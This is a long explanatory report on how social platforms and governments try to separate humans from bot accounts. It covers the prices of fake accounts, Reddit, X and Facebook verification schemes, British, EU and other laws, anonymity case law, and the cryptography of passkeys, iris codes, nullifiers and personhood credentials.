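"The costs are absolutely trivial," Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, said in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). The exceptions are Japan and Australia, where the Cambridge team attributes high prices to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. A platform that relies on Japanese phone numbers therefore relies partly on an identity check carried out by someone else.

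These are asking prices, and a working account can cost more. The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index's *Methodology* explains that the index averages several vendors' listed prices, giving more weight to those with more verifications for sale. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. If a buyer paid 26 cents for every attempt, successful or not, a working account would cost about $1.24 from the first vendor and at most 29 cents from the second. Platforms can now recognise many of the cheap virtual numbers sold to businesses, but a number on an ordinary SIM card looks like any other customer's.

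Prices also respond to demand. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of a fake account rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. The researchers found no such rise on Facebook or Instagram. They suggest this is because Telegram and WhatsApp show users' phone numbers, so an operator needs local ones, whereas most readers would not notice that a Facebook account posting about an American election was registered in Russia.

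Higher account prices deter people seeking profit more than people with a political budget. At ten cents each, $10,000 buys 100,000 accounts. At the Japanese price of about $5, it buys about 2,000, which may be enough for a government. Buyers can also pay for fake engagement without opening accounts themselves. A 2022 study found that about ten euros would buy 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments on a typical post.

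A phone check takes little effort for most honest newcomers, because they already have a number. But it is an obstacle for people who share a phone, have no phone, or have reason to fear a record linking their number to what they write.

### Fees, waiting periods and posting limits

A fee puts a price on every account, whatever vendors charge for phone numbers. The discussion site MetaFilter has long charged new members a one-time fee of $5, so 40 accounts there would cost $200. In 2023, X tried charging new users in New Zealand and the Philippines $1 a year to post, which is ten times the average price of a phone verification for X.

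MetaFilter is weak evidence that fees keep bots out, because the site is also small and closely moderated. Spammers may stay away because it has few readers to sell to. The drawbacks for newcomers are clearer. A dollar is worth far more to some people than to others, some have no bank card, and a payment usually reveals the payer's name to somebody. Even people who could easily pay may not bother for a site they have never used.

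Waiting periods delay newcomers instead of charging them. Many Reddit communities block posts from accounts below a certain age. One moderator, worried that bot farms were using a new privacy setting to hide their posting history, proposed limiting the setting to accounts at least a year old. The moderator's reasoning was "Increase the $ cost of bot farming to reduce bot farms."

Making new accounts wait 30 days before they can post hurts an honest newcomer more than a patient bot operator. Somebody whose boiler has just broken can't wait that long to ask a plumbing forum about it. An operator can open 1,000 accounts every month and, after the first month, always have 1,000 ready to use. The wait mainly helps by giving the platform more time to notice the bot accounts.

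Posting limits make more sense because they increase the number of accounts an operator needs. If new accounts can post only five times a day, a spammer who wants to post 1,000 times a day needs 200 of them. Those accounts cost $20 at ten cents each and $986 at the Japanese price. Few newcomers want to post that often, so most would never notice the limit, though someone who answers every reply to a popular first post would.

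X tightened its limits on automated replies on 23 February 2026. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that programs using X's official interface can now reply to a post only if its author has mentioned their account or quoted one of the account's posts. The rule also stops harmless bots from offering help that nobody asked for. Automated replies continued, and in July X removed 42,000 accounts that were still sending them.

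### Invitations and vouching

A site can also admit only people whom an existing member invites. Lobsters, a forum for programmers, works this way and shows on each member's profile who invited them. If a spammer gets in, the moderators can see who invited them and check that member's other invitees. This gives members who value their accounts a reason not to sell invitations.

When a site requires invitations, its record of who invited whom matters more than the invitation itself. Douceur objected that an attacker with a few false identities can use them to vouch for more, and this applies to any site that merely counts recommendations. If the site keeps a record, moderators can trace all those accounts back to one careless or dishonest member and remove them together, though they may also remove honest people whom the same member invited.

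Invitations suit small communities that don't want to grow quickly. They are free, but they exclude anyone who doesn't already know a member, and members tend to invite people like themselves. They would have been a poor answer to Digg's bot problem because Digg also had too few human users.

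## Who now asks users to verify themselves, and how much do they ask for?

Several platforms now ask some of their users to verify themselves, as well as trying to detect bots. Triggered checks apply only to accounts that a platform already suspects. Optional checks are open to anyone and usually earn the user a badge. Compulsory checks apply to everyone who wants an account, because either the network or the law requires them. The proof required ranges from a touch on a fingerprint sensor to a passport.

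### Checks on suspect accounts

Reddit asks for the least. Steve Huffman announced its scheme on 25 March 2026 in a post headed "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)", according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026). The name tags are "App" labels, which have appeared on the profiles of permitted bots since 31 March. Developers get the label by registering their software, as Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) explains. The owner of a covert spam bot has no reason to register it, so an account without a label may still be a bot.

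Reddit asks users to prove they are human only if their behaviour looks automated, for instance because they post too fast. It expects this to be rare. According to Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*, the company wants to know that a human runs the account without learning who that person is.

Reddit prefers to check people with passkeys, which are login keys stored on a phone or computer that the owner unlocks with a fingerprint, face or PIN. It admits that a passkey proves only that "a human probably did something", not that the person has just one account. It is also considering outside services that use biometrics (body measurements), such as World ID, a credential for people who have had their irises scanned. Reddit calls government ID the "least secure, least private, and least preferred" method, and uses it where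 countries such as Britain and Australia require it.

X introduced a similar check in October 2026. When its systems flag an account as possibly run by software, X asks the user for a selfie video or for Face ID or Touch ID, the face and fingerprint locks on Apple devices. Hutchinson (2026), in *X adds liveness check to counter bots*, reports that users will soon be able to wave a hand at the camera instead, which he thinks could be less intrusive. X requires an official ID check only from users who want a share of its advertising revenue, and uses an outside firm, Au10tix, to carry it out.

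Triggered checks make a detector's mistakes less harmful. The detector in the earlier example flagged 90 bots and 45 people among 1,000 accounts. If the platform deleted all 135 accounts, the 45 people would lose theirs. If it asked for a selfie video instead, most of them could be back within minutes, though those without a working camera, or with a good reason not to send their face to X, would still be locked out. The platform would not check the 10 bots that the detector missed.

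Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026), summarising The Verge, reports that Reddit will also require every visitor to log in to read the site, and that Huffman gave scraping and automated traffic as a key reason. Visitors will not have to prove they are human, so they can keep reading with a throwaway account, though Reddit can then link everything read under that account.

### Facebook's free badge

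Meta's *Introducing Facebook Verified* (2026) describes an optional check that asks for somewhat more than Reddit's. A user records a short selfie video, and Meta compares the face with the photographs on their profile. If they match, the user gets a free badge that appears on their profile, in groups, and on Facebook Marketplace and Facebook Dating. Meta announced the scheme on 24 July 2026 and began introducing it in a few countries three days later.

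Meta's reason for verifying users is that AI "makes it easier to generate content, profiles, and messages". A buyer on Marketplace or someone about to accept a date wants to know that they are dealing with a real person. Meta adds that the verification badge is not an endorsement and doesn't guarantee that the holder is trustworthy.

Meta's free Facebook badge is only for adults in good standing, which rules out anyone whose account shows signs of fraud or fake behaviour. Meta also excludes Pages, which businesses and public figures use, and accounts in its professional mode for creators. PPC Land's *Meta's free Facebook badge blocks Pages, ProMode and under-18 accounts* (2026) notes that this leaves brands and creators without the new sign of trust.

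The badge is optional, but the scheme can still affect people who don't get one. If nine sellers of second-hand bicycles have a badge and the tenth doesn't, buyers may avoid the tenth, even if she just doesn't want to send Meta a video of her face.

### What Clean Up the Internet found wrong with the badge

The most detailed criticism comes from Clean Up the Internet, a British group that campaigns for users to be able to verify themselves and to avoid accounts that haven't. Writing for the group in *Meta’s new “Facebook Verified” badge*, Babbs and Stewardson (2026) welcome a free and visible badge but find several gaps in what Meta has published.

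One objection to Meta's video check is that it seems to compare the video only with the user's own profile photographs, not with an independent source such as a passport office's records. A fraudster calling himself Mark on one profile and Peter on another could upload his own pictures to both, record two genuine videos and get two badges. Meta has not published a limit on how many accounts one face can verify, though it may enforce one by comparing each new video with earlier ones.

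Babbs and Stewardson also note that Meta hasn't explained how it would stop synthetic identities. Someone could generate pictures of a person who doesn't exist and then a video of the same face. If the video passed Meta's check, the badge would be false on Meta's own terms, because no real person would match the profile.

The check makes one common fraud harder. A scammer who copies a soldier's photographs to start an online romance would now also need a convincing video of that soldier to get a badge. The badge therefore has some value on a dating service, even though it doesn't confirm a user's name.

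Meta writes that a user verifies once and the badge then "travels with you across Facebook". Babbs and Stewardson found no mention of further checks, either periodically or when a profile's details change. If a thief takes over a badged account, other users may still trust the badge.

Meta's older, paid badge has already shown this weakness. *Verified scams* (2026), an investigation by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, found 170 profiles with a blue tick that had published 67,000 fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram in the first three months of 2026, nearly 400 each. Scammers had used some of the accounts to impersonate athletes, politicians and journalists. They had stolen others, which shows that criminals find a badge worth stealing. The figures don't measure how well selfie checks work, because the paid scheme, Meta Verified, is separate from the free one.

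Babbs and Stewardson also complain that Meta hasn't tied the badge to a particular risk, set any targets or explained how it will handle the data. Without a target, outsiders can't tell whether the scheme is working. If a million people get the badge and scams on Marketplace don't fall, Meta could still call the scheme a success, since it promised only a signal that real people are there.

### Networks that admit only verified people

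Whoop, an American company that makes a fitness band, opened a social feed called WHOOP Humans to its members on 12 November 2026. Members can post photographs, comment, and choose which readings their friends and family see, such as sleep, recovery after exercise and heart rate. McNeal (2026) reports in *WHOOP Humans turns your sleep, recovery, and workouts into an AI-free social feed* that the company describes the feed as "entirely human". Its founder, Will Ahmed, called it "the most verifiably human network ever launched", with a verified heartbeat behind every account.

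Whoop's announcement, covered in *WHOOP Humans lets 3 million members share health data with friends* (Rijo, 2026), gives little evidence that its members are verified. The readings come from a sensor, but Whoop describes no identity check when an account opens and no way to confirm that the account holder is wearing the band, which would record a real heartbeat on anyone's wrist. Comments and photographs are ordinary posts, and a member could use a chatbot to produce them.

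The feed may have few bots for other reasons. Every account requires a membership, which costs far more than the phone verifications sold for X accounts at ten cents each. Members mostly follow people they know, and spammers have little to gain from reaching a member's friends. Whoop has more than three million members, but some may not use the feed.

W Social, a Swedish company building a European social network for "verified humans", asks for the most. It checks members' passports or other official documents and requires them to be at least 18. W Social's *The Constitution of W* (2026) blames existing networks for "bots, filter bubbles, engineered polarisation and machines pretending to be people" and promises "trust in who is on the other side of the conversation". The trial version opened to the public on 17 June, according to W Social's *The European social network for verified humans*,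 although people still had to apply for access in the autumn.

W Social says people can join anonymously. Other members don't have to know a user's name, though the company's check starts with it. The company promises not to store ID information after the check without the user's consent. But to limit each person to one account, it would have to keep at least a code derived from the ID document.

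W's users also see posts from accounts that W hasn't checked. The network uses the AT Protocol, an open system developed by its rival Bluesky that lets users of one service see posts from another. W's home page has displayed a post by an EU commissioner from a Bluesky address. The members W advertises also include a German bank and a home-nursing company, so not every account on W represents a single person.

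In January 2026 Forbes reported that OpenAI was working on a network for humans only. According to a summary by the consultancy Gend, *OpenAI’s Biometric Social Network*, the report mentioned Apple's Face ID and the Orb, the device that scans irises for World ID, as possible checks. *OpenAI's Biometric Social Network Aims to Distinguish Real Users from Bots* (Miller, 2026) describes an early-stage project with a team of fewer than ten. The choice of check would matter because Face ID shows that a phone's owner is holding it, while the Orb is meant to stop one person from registering twice.

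| Scheme | Who takes part | What the platform checks | What other users see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Accounts that look automated | A passkey or an outside biometric service; official ID where the law requires it | An "App" label on permitted bots |
| X | Accounts that look automated | A selfie video, Face ID or Touch ID | Nothing, as far as X has announced |
| Facebook Verified | Eligible adults who choose to | A selfie video against the profile's photographs | A badge |
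| WHOOP Humans | Everyone on the feed | Readings from a fitness band | Health data that the member shares |
| W Social | Everyone who joins as a person | A passport or other official document | The member's chosen name |

W requires its members to verify themselves, but nobody has to join W. When a rule requires verification on every large network, users cannot avoid it by switching to another large network.

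### Britain's optional verification and filter

Section 64 of Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* requires the largest platforms, which the Act calls Category 1 services, to offer identity verification to all adult users, but it doesn't require users to accept it. Verification can be of any kind and need not involve documents. Section 15(9) requires the same platforms to let adults filter out users who haven't verified themselves. In July 2026 Ofcom, the communications regulator, named Facebook as a Category 1 service.

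According to Ofcom's *Summary of each section* (2026), the filter must stop unverified users from interacting with the posts of anyone who switches it on, and must make that person less likely to see what unverified users post. The rationale is that anonymity fuels online abuse, and Ofcom cites evidence that anonymous and fake profiles are a risk factor for several kinds of crime.

Verification under this law may become less optional as more people use the filter. For example, a nurse might post about her hospital under a pseudonym and have 1,000 followers. If 300 of them switch the filter on, she can no longer reply to them, and they will see less of what she writes. If 900 do, she has to choose between verifying herself and losing most of her audience.

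Ofcom proposes to leave platforms a lot of freedom. They would decide which functions the filter covers, provided that it benefits users and doesn't materially interfere with the service's "core offering". A platform could argue that its main feed is the core offering and apply the filter only to comments and messages. For verification, Ofcom's draft guidance sets out four principles:

- **Relevance:** the details that a platform checks fit the purpose of its scheme.
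- **Reliability:** the platform and its users can be confident that people are what they claim to be.
- **Inclusivity:** the process does not unduly exclude any adult.
- **Clarity:** users understand what verification means on that service.

Babbs and Stewardson tested Facebook Verified against Ofcom's draft guidance and concluded that the badge would arguably meet many of the requirements. Under the guidance, a scheme is judged largely against the purpose the platform chose for it, so a vague purpose is easy to satisfy. The badge would be most likely to fail on reliability, because Meta compares only the user's own pictures. Ofcom would only encourage platforms to document how they applied the guidance.

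If Meta's badge counted as verification, a fraudster who had put his face on several profiles would pass the filter, while the nurse who refused to send a video would not. Babbs and Stewardson therefore want Ofcom to say how robust a scheme must be before its users can pass. But Ofcom has a reason not to be too strict. Under section 65 it must consider whether vulnerable adults are likely to be able to use the form of verification on offer, and many people have no passport or driving licence. A strict standard would also require platforms to collect more documents.

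The British rules are not final. Ofcom's *Giving users more choice, control and trust in their online experience* (2026) opened the consultation, which ran from 10 July to 2 October. The law firm Bristows, in *Online safety*, expects a final decision by mid-2027. Meta launched its badge two weeks after the consultation opened and hasn't said whether it intends the badge to meet the British duty.

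### The EU's identity wallet

The European Union has put the duty mainly on governments. A regulation that took effect in May 2024 requires each member state to offer at least one identity wallet, a phone app that holds official credentials, by late December 2026. A year after that, banks, telecoms companies and other larger businesses that have to identify customers securely must accept the wallet from any customer who asks to use it.

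Very large online platforms, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also accept a wallet from anyone who chooses to use one, if they require users to authenticate themselves. They may ask only for the data that the service needs. A Facebook user could then ask to log in with a wallet instead of a password. The regulation doesn't require Facebook to find out its users' names or anybody to have a wallet.

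It also bars services from refusing pseudonyms unless EU or national law requires them to identify the user. A wallet can prove a single fact, such as being over 18, without revealing a name. But wallets will also make checks cheaper for platforms. A network that now has to inspect photographs of passports could instead ask for a credential that takes a few seconds to show. Sites that never thought a passport check was worth the trouble may start asking for proof, even though the law doesn't require them to.

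### Age limits as a route to checking adults

Laws that keep children off social media may lead platforms to check far more people than any of the platforms' own verification schemes do, even though the laws don't mention bots. To turn away users under 16, a platform has to at least estimate everyone's age.

A platform does not necessarily have to ask every user for proof of age, because its own records can show that some are adults. An account opened in 2009, for example, can't belong to a 15-year-old today unless it has changed hands. If a platform has 1,000 users, 50 of them children, and can tell from its records that 900 are adults, it needs to check only the other 100, of whom 50 are adults. The number of adults who must prove their age therefore depends on how much of this guesswork a regulator will accept.

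Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required large platforms to take "reasonable steps" to keep people under 16 from having accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million for those that don't. Platforms can estimate age from a user's behaviour or face, and the law forbids them to make government ID the only option. The Australian government says platforms had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-January 2026.

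Britain announced its own ban for under-16s in June 2026, to take effect in May 2027 (Sanders, 2026, *Reddit users fume at new age verification enforcement*). Ofcom considers four methods of checking age highly effective: facial age estimation, bank checks, digital ID and photo ID (Telecompaper, *Ofcom recommends photo ID needed for social media age checks*). It expects that some 16- and 17-year-olds without valid photo ID will have to do something to get online.

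Under the plan, adults whom a platform can't recognise as adults will have to hand over some proof, such as ID, a face scan or a bank's confirmation. *Say No to ID for online access* (2026), by the campaign group Open Rights Group, overstates this when it argues that all adults would have to show ID, but its underlying point about handing over data is sound. The group fears that companies could use the data for profiling or lose it in a breach.

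On 7 December 2026 Reddit announced that it would use automatic tools to identify users who seem to be under 18 and stop them from receiving chat requests or seeing adult content. Reddit says that most users will notice no change and won't need to verify their age. Sanders reports that many were furious nonetheless, and that some threatened to delete their accounts if Reddit asked for government ID. Users also objected to Persona, the outside company that runs the checks.

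In the United States, a House committee approved the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, or KIDS Act, in March 2026. The package would give platforms duties towards minors, and so a strong reason to find out which of their users are minors. Biometric Update mentions another House bill that would make operating system providers verify users' ages, which would move the check from each site to the device. Either bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

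An age check is a poor defence against bots, since one adult can pass it for any number of accounts. That may not matter to any government that wants the check mainly to protect children. But a site that has paid for a system to check faces or documents can easily use it for other purposes.

### Governments that want names

China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires online services to obtain people's real identity before letting them post, typically through a phone number registered to an ID card. Users can still display a pseudonym.

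In July 2025 China added a national network ID. People who register with their ID card and a face scan receive a code of letters and digits, which they can give platforms instead of their name and ID number. The system is officially voluntary. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported in May 2025 that about 6 million people had already registered, a tiny share of China's internet users.

The government presents the network ID as protection for personal data, and it does reduce what each company has to store. But it protects people only from the companies, because the authorities issue the ID and can find out whose it is. Under the personhood credentials that Adler and colleagues propose, two sites could not work out that they have the same user, even with the issuer's help.

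The Philippines nearly adopted a similar requirement. In 2022 its Congress passed a SIM card registration bill that would also have made people register social media accounts under their legal names. President Rodrigo Duterte vetoed it because of the social media rule, and the law his successor signed later that year covered only SIM cards. A more recent proposal would verify the holders of Meta accounts.

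In December 2025, after the attack on a Jewish gathering at Bondi Beach in Sydney, the government of the Australian state of Victoria announced plans to make platforms identify anonymous users accused of hate speech. A platform that couldn't do so might have to pay the damages itself. The plan looks much narrower than China's law because only accused users would lose their anonymity. But a platform can name an accused user only if it already knows who they are, so its safest course would be to collect every Victorian user's identity in advance. That would make verification close to compulsory for all of them.

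### The right to speak anonymously

A general duty to reveal one's name is hard to defend under American law. In *Talley v. California* (1960) the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles rule that every leaflet must carry the names of the people behind it. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) it ruled for Margaret McIntyre, whom Ohio had fined $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. The Court held that the First Amendment protects an author's decision to remain anonymous, and noted that people may have good reasons to do so, such as fear of retaliation.

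Because the First Amendment restrains governments and not companies, it gives anonymous speech strong protection against laws but almost none against a platform's terms of service. Congress probably could not order every Facebook user to register under a legal name, but Meta may require it, and a network such as W Social could check passports in the United States.

Age checks are harder to classify because they burden adults' speech but aren't meant to identify anyone. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic sites verify visitors' ages. It reasoned that a state may keep such material from children and that the burden on adults was incidental. Most social media posts are not pornographic, and children have a right to read many of them.

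Lower courts have used that difference to block several state social media laws, including those in Arkansas and Ohio. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its law while a challenge to it continued, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. A federal law with a similar age check for general social media would face the same challenge.

American courts also limit the unmasking of individual users. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), which many other courts have followed, a New Jersey court refused to let a company learn who had criticised it on a message board. It held that a plaintiff must try to notify the anonymous poster, identify the exact statements and produce evidence for its claim. The judge then weighs the strength of the case against the right to speak anonymously.

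Europe protects anonymity less absolutely, but its courts give it some weight. In *Standard Verlagsgesellschaft v. Austria (No. 3)* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found that Austrian courts had violated a newspaper's freedom of expression by ordering it to hand over details of readers who had insulted politicians in its comment section. It reached this conclusion because the Austrian courts had not weighed the value of anonymous debate against the politicians' interests. South Korea's Constitutional Court went further in 2012, when it struck down a law that required users of large websites to verify their identity.

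German law limits what a private platform may demand. Online services must allow anonymous or pseudonymous use where this is technically possible and reasonable. In 2022 the Federal Court of Justice applied an earlier version of this rule to two people whose Facebook accounts dated from before the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. It held that Facebook could ask for their real names when they registered, but had to let them appear to other users under a pseudonym.

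## How can a site check that a user is a person?

Alice Moreau, the invented birdwatcher, could satisfy her forum by unlocking her phone, sending a selfie video, photographing her passport, having her irises scanned or showing a credential from an identity wallet. Each method involves different devices and companies, and these determine what the forum learns about her and who else keeps a record. The hardest thing to establish is that she has only one account, which requires comparing her with everyone who enrolled before her. Cryptographers have spent decades looking for ways to do this without creating a record of everything she does afterwards.

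### Unlocking a phone

A passkey is a pair of long numbers, called keys, that Alice's phone creates when she registers with the forum. The phone keeps the private key and sends the forum the public one. When she logs in, the forum sends a random number. The phone asks for her fingerprint, face or PIN, then uses the private key to sign the number, which means computing an answer that nobody without that key could produce. The forum checks the answer with the public key. Because the random number is different each time, a thief who records an answer cannot reuse it.

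Alice's fingerprint never leaves the phone. The forum receives only the signature and a note that the phone checked its user. The phone also makes a new pair of keys for every site, so the forum and a chess site cannot compare keys to find out that they share a member.

A passkey is meant to show that somebody who could unlock the device approved the login. If Alice's sister knows the PIN to Alice's phone, she can log in as Alice. Alice can also create ten passkeys for ten accounts on the same phone, and a program can imitate a phone by generating keys and reporting a fingerprint check that never happened.

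A site can ask for a statement, signed by the manufacturer, that the keys are in a genuine device, but passkeys synced between devices through a cloud account often come without one. Some Apple devices can show that they are genuine in a similar way, which spares their owners a CAPTCHA, as Porcelli (2026) explains in *Clear Human Web*, a proposal for websites that admit only visitors whom a person vouches for. These checks keep out software that imitates a phone, but a bot operator with many real phones would pass.

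### A selfie video

For a liveness check, Alice records a short video of her face. Software looks for signs, such as a lack of depth or odd reflections, that the camera is filming a photograph, a screen or a mask. Some systems also ask her to turn her head. Others flash coloured light from her own screen and check that the colours on her skin change to match.

People can fool a selfie check by holding something fake up to the camera, or by bypassing the camera and feeding a prepared video straight into the software. Asking the user to turn their head will expose a printed photograph, but it won't stop a program that generates a moving face on demand. In 2024 Adler and colleagues urged standards bodies to reconsider how much they trust selfie checks that aren't backed by other evidence.

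A liveness check doesn't identify the person. To do that, software reduces the face to a list of numbers, called a template, and compares it with another template. It may compare Alice with one photograph, such as the one on her profile, or with every existing member to see whether she already has an account. Comparing her with everyone is much harder to do accurately. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. An impostor compared with one photograph would almost never pass. But if the forum had 10 million members, an honest newcomer would match about ten of them by accident. The forum could require a closer match, but it would then miss more people who open a second account after growing a beard or when the light is bad.

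The video goes to the forum or, often, to a company the forum hires. That company may keep the video, keep only the template, or delete both and tell the forum that Alice passed. UC Today's *What If You Weren’t Actually There* reports that World, the company behind the iris scan, now also offers a selfie check for less sensitive uses.

### A passport and a matching face

A document check starts with a photograph of the passport. Software reads the printed details and compares them with the two lines of letters and digits at the foot of the page, which include check digits. If Alice was born on 12 August 1974, her date of birth appears there as 740812. Multiplying those digits by 7, 3, 1, 7, 3 and 1 and adding the results gives 122, and the check digit is the last digit of that total, 2. This catches a misread digit but not a forgery, because a forger can calculate the correct check digit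 too.

The chip in a modern passport is much harder to fake. It holds the name, date of birth and photograph with a digital signature from the issuing country, and Alice's phone can read it when she holds the passport against it. If a forger changes a single letter, the signature no longer matches. Adler and colleagues note that American identity cards often have no such chip, so sites depend on a photograph or video that can be faked. Some paid services check American licences against official records but do not compare the photograph with the one on file, so a fraudster who puts his own face on a copy of somebody else's licence might get through.

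Finally, Alice records a selfie, and software compares her face with the passport photograph. Without this check, anyone with a picture of her passport could pass as her.

If all this works, the check proves who Alice is and that she was present. Recording which document numbers have been used isn't enough to limit her to one account, because she could open one with her passport and another with her driving licence.

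The company that runs the check may learn more about a user than the forum does. Porcelli cites a study of American states that require age checks, which found that one provider serves more than 60% of the sites that verify. That provider often asks users for a photograph of their face, an official document and the site they want to visit.

### Why a limit of one account needs enrolment

Unlocking a phone and recording a video are both things that Alice can do again tomorrow under another name. As Douceur showed, a system without a central authority can prevent this only if it meets three conditions, which no large system could:

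1. Every participant has nearly the same resources, such as computing power.
2. Everybody tests all the names at the same time.
3. If members can vouch for newcomers, the number of vouchers required is greater than the number of dishonest participants in the whole system.

The tests have to be simultaneous even if members vouch honestly. Suppose a network has 1,000 honest members and admits anyone five of them vouch for. Each member vouches only for newcomers who solve a puzzle, and an attacker has one computer, which can solve one puzzle at a time. The attacker approaches five members under one name, solves their puzzle, then approaches the next five under another name. Every member vouches honestly, and the attacker is admitted under 200 names.

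A site could check that users are people by requiring their attention instead of computing power. Porcelli describes Idena, a network whose members all took a test at the same time so that nobody could take it twice. A platform with a billion users across every time zone could hardly do that, and even on Idena some members rented out their accounts.

An authority that certifies people avoids these conditions, but it still needs a way to tell whether it has certified someone before. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offered no method for this. Adler and colleagues describe three:

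- The authority can rely on official documents, and so on the work a state has already done to register its citizens.
- It can measure part of the body and compare the result with everyone else's.
- It can ask people it already trusts to vouch for people they know. This is good evidence that Alice exists but weak evidence that she is new, because her colleagues could vouch for her once and her birdwatching friends again.

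The forum has to trust how the authority enrols people, but the authority does not have to run the forum or tell it who Alice is.

### An iris scan

World ID enrols people by photographing their face and irises with a device called the Orb, to confirm that each person is a unique human (Torpey, 2026, *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes Before Your Next Zoom Call*). Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded World, which runs World ID. According to UC Today, more than 18 million people have enrolled.

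The Orb turns the pattern of each iris into a string of ones and zeros called an iris code. Codes from different eyes differ in about half their digits, as two series of coin tosses would. Codes from two photographs of the same eye differ in far fewer. If Alice's code is close to one already in the database, she has enrolled before.

World's comparisons have to be extremely accurate because it makes so many. With 18 million people on file, a false match in one of every 1.8 billion comparisons would turn away one honest newcomer in 100. That error rate is 1,800 times lower than the one in a million in the face example.

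The Orb computes the code itself, but servers compare it with everyone else's. Tools for Humanity, which makes the Orb, once ran this comparison service, according to WorldDAO's *Biometric Uniqueness Service*, an older description of the system. World now splits each code into pieces and gives them to outside organisations. Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships* names the engineering firm Nethermind and three universities, Erlangen-Nuremberg, Berkeley and KAIST in South Korea. Least Authority's *World* (2024), a notice of a security audit, records that the system went from two servers to three.

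One common way to split a secret among three servers is to break it into three pieces and give each server two of them. If the secret is the digit 7, the pieces could be three digits whose sum ends in 7, such as 5, 8 and 4. The first server gets 5 and 8, the second gets 8 and 4, and the third gets 4 and 5. The first server doesn't have the 4, so based on its two pieces the secret could be any digit from 0 to 9. The servers can still calculate with the secret. To add another secret, 6, split as 1, 2 and 3, they add the matching pieces and keep only the last digits, which gives 6, 0 and 7. Those add up to 13, which ends in 3, as does 7 + 6. Comparing iris codes takes many more steps but works on the same idea.

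Two servers that pooled their pieces would have all three and could read the secret. *BioBind* (2026) describes World's published method as safe under "semi-honest, honest-majority assumptions", meaning that all the servers follow the agreed procedure, even if their operators try to learn from the data they see, and that most of them do not collude. Splitting the data also does not prevent the system from finding the same person to be new twice. This can happen when two Orbs scan the person in the same minute and each search finishes before the other scan reaches the database.

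Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* quotes World as saying that the Orb encrypts its data, sends it to the user's phone and then deletes it, and that neither World nor Tools for Humanity ever has access to the images. Users have to trust that the deletion happens. Adler and colleagues note that outsiders can hardly rule out a hidden way into such a device, and that publishing its design, as World has done, helps but doesn't remove the doubt. Someone who took control of an Orb might also enrol people who do not exist, and the servers would receive only codes that matched no earlier ones.

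The scan is used only at enrolment. When Alice joins the forum, her phone proves that it holds a secret belonging to someone who passed the scan. The proof shows that this person is one of the 18 million, but not which one. It does not show whether Alice is holding the phone at that moment.

### Recognising a returning user without knowing who it is

If the forum doesn't learn which enrolled person Alice is, it needs another way to notice when she tries to register twice. It can ask for a nullifier, a code computed from her secret and the site's name. The calculation uses a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length code that nobody can turn back into the text.

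A toy version of the calculation shows the idea. Give each site a number, raise it to the power of the user's secret, and keep the remainder after dividing by 23. Suppose Alice's secret is 5, the forum's number is 2 and the chess site's is 3:

- At the forum she gets 2⁵ = 32, which leaves 9.
- At the chess site she gets 3⁵ = 243, which leaves 13.
- Bob, whose secret is 6, gets 2⁶ = 64 at the forum, which leaves 18.

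If Alice tries to open a second account at the forum, she gets 9 again, and the forum refuses. If the forum bans her, it adds 9 to its list of banned numbers. Her number at the chess site is 13, and comparing the two sites' lists does not reveal that 9 and 13 belong to the same person. With numbers this small, anyone could try every possible secret, but real secrets are far too long to guess.

Alice must also prove that her secret belongs to a genuine enrolment, or she could invent a new secret for every account. Her phone does this with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here it shows that she knows a secret belonging to somebody on the issuer's list, and that 9 is the correct code for that secret at this forum.

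Without the secret, the forum would store a hash of only Alice's passport number and the forum's name. Passport numbers often have nine characters, and if all nine were digits there would be only a billion possibilities. Anyone who stole the forum's records could hash every possible number within minutes and find hers. Ethereum IPTF, a privacy group connected with the Ethereum blockchain, describes a remedy in which several servers each hold part of an additional secret key used in the calculation. The servers limit how often anyone can send them requests, since otherwise a thief could use them to try every number.

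The inputs to the hash also determine what sites can find out. According to *world_id_primitives*, World ID's code documentation, the nullifier in the current version depends on the user, the site and the action. The forum could define "open an account" and "vote on the new rule" as separate actions. Alice could then do each once, and the nullifiers would not connect her vote with her account. World also has a "session" nullifier, which does not guarantee uniqueness, so a site that used it to count people might count Alice several times.

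A nullifier that leaves out the site's name causes the opposite problem. Porcelli finds this problem in a protocol being developed for web browsers, in which each credential produces one nullifier per period for all sites. Either two sites can recognise Alice by the same code, or she can use her credential on only one site until the period ends.

### Personhood credentials

Adler and colleagues' personhood credential has two requirements. Each issuer must give a person only one credential, and nobody should be able to link what the holder does on different sites. To meet them, the issuer enrols each person once, and she then uses zero-knowledge proofs to show sites that she holds a credential. Each site knows her by a separate code name, called a nullifier.

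The scheme relies on AI systems being unable to appear in person or break modern cryptography. Enrolment must include a step that took place offline, possibly years earlier. A passport would count, because its holder had to complete offline steps to get it.

Suppose a government department is the issuer. Alice's phone creates a secret and a matching public key. The department checks her passport, notes that it has issued a credential for that passport number, and adds her public key to a list of thousands of others, without recording which key is hers. Later she proves to the forum that her secret matches a key on the list, without showing which one. The department cannot work out her nullifier, because it never had her secret, and it doesn't learn that she used the credential. But if it adds one key a day and keeps a dated record of its visitors, it can match each key to a visitor. Adler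 and colleagues therefore warn issuers about details such as the time of issue.

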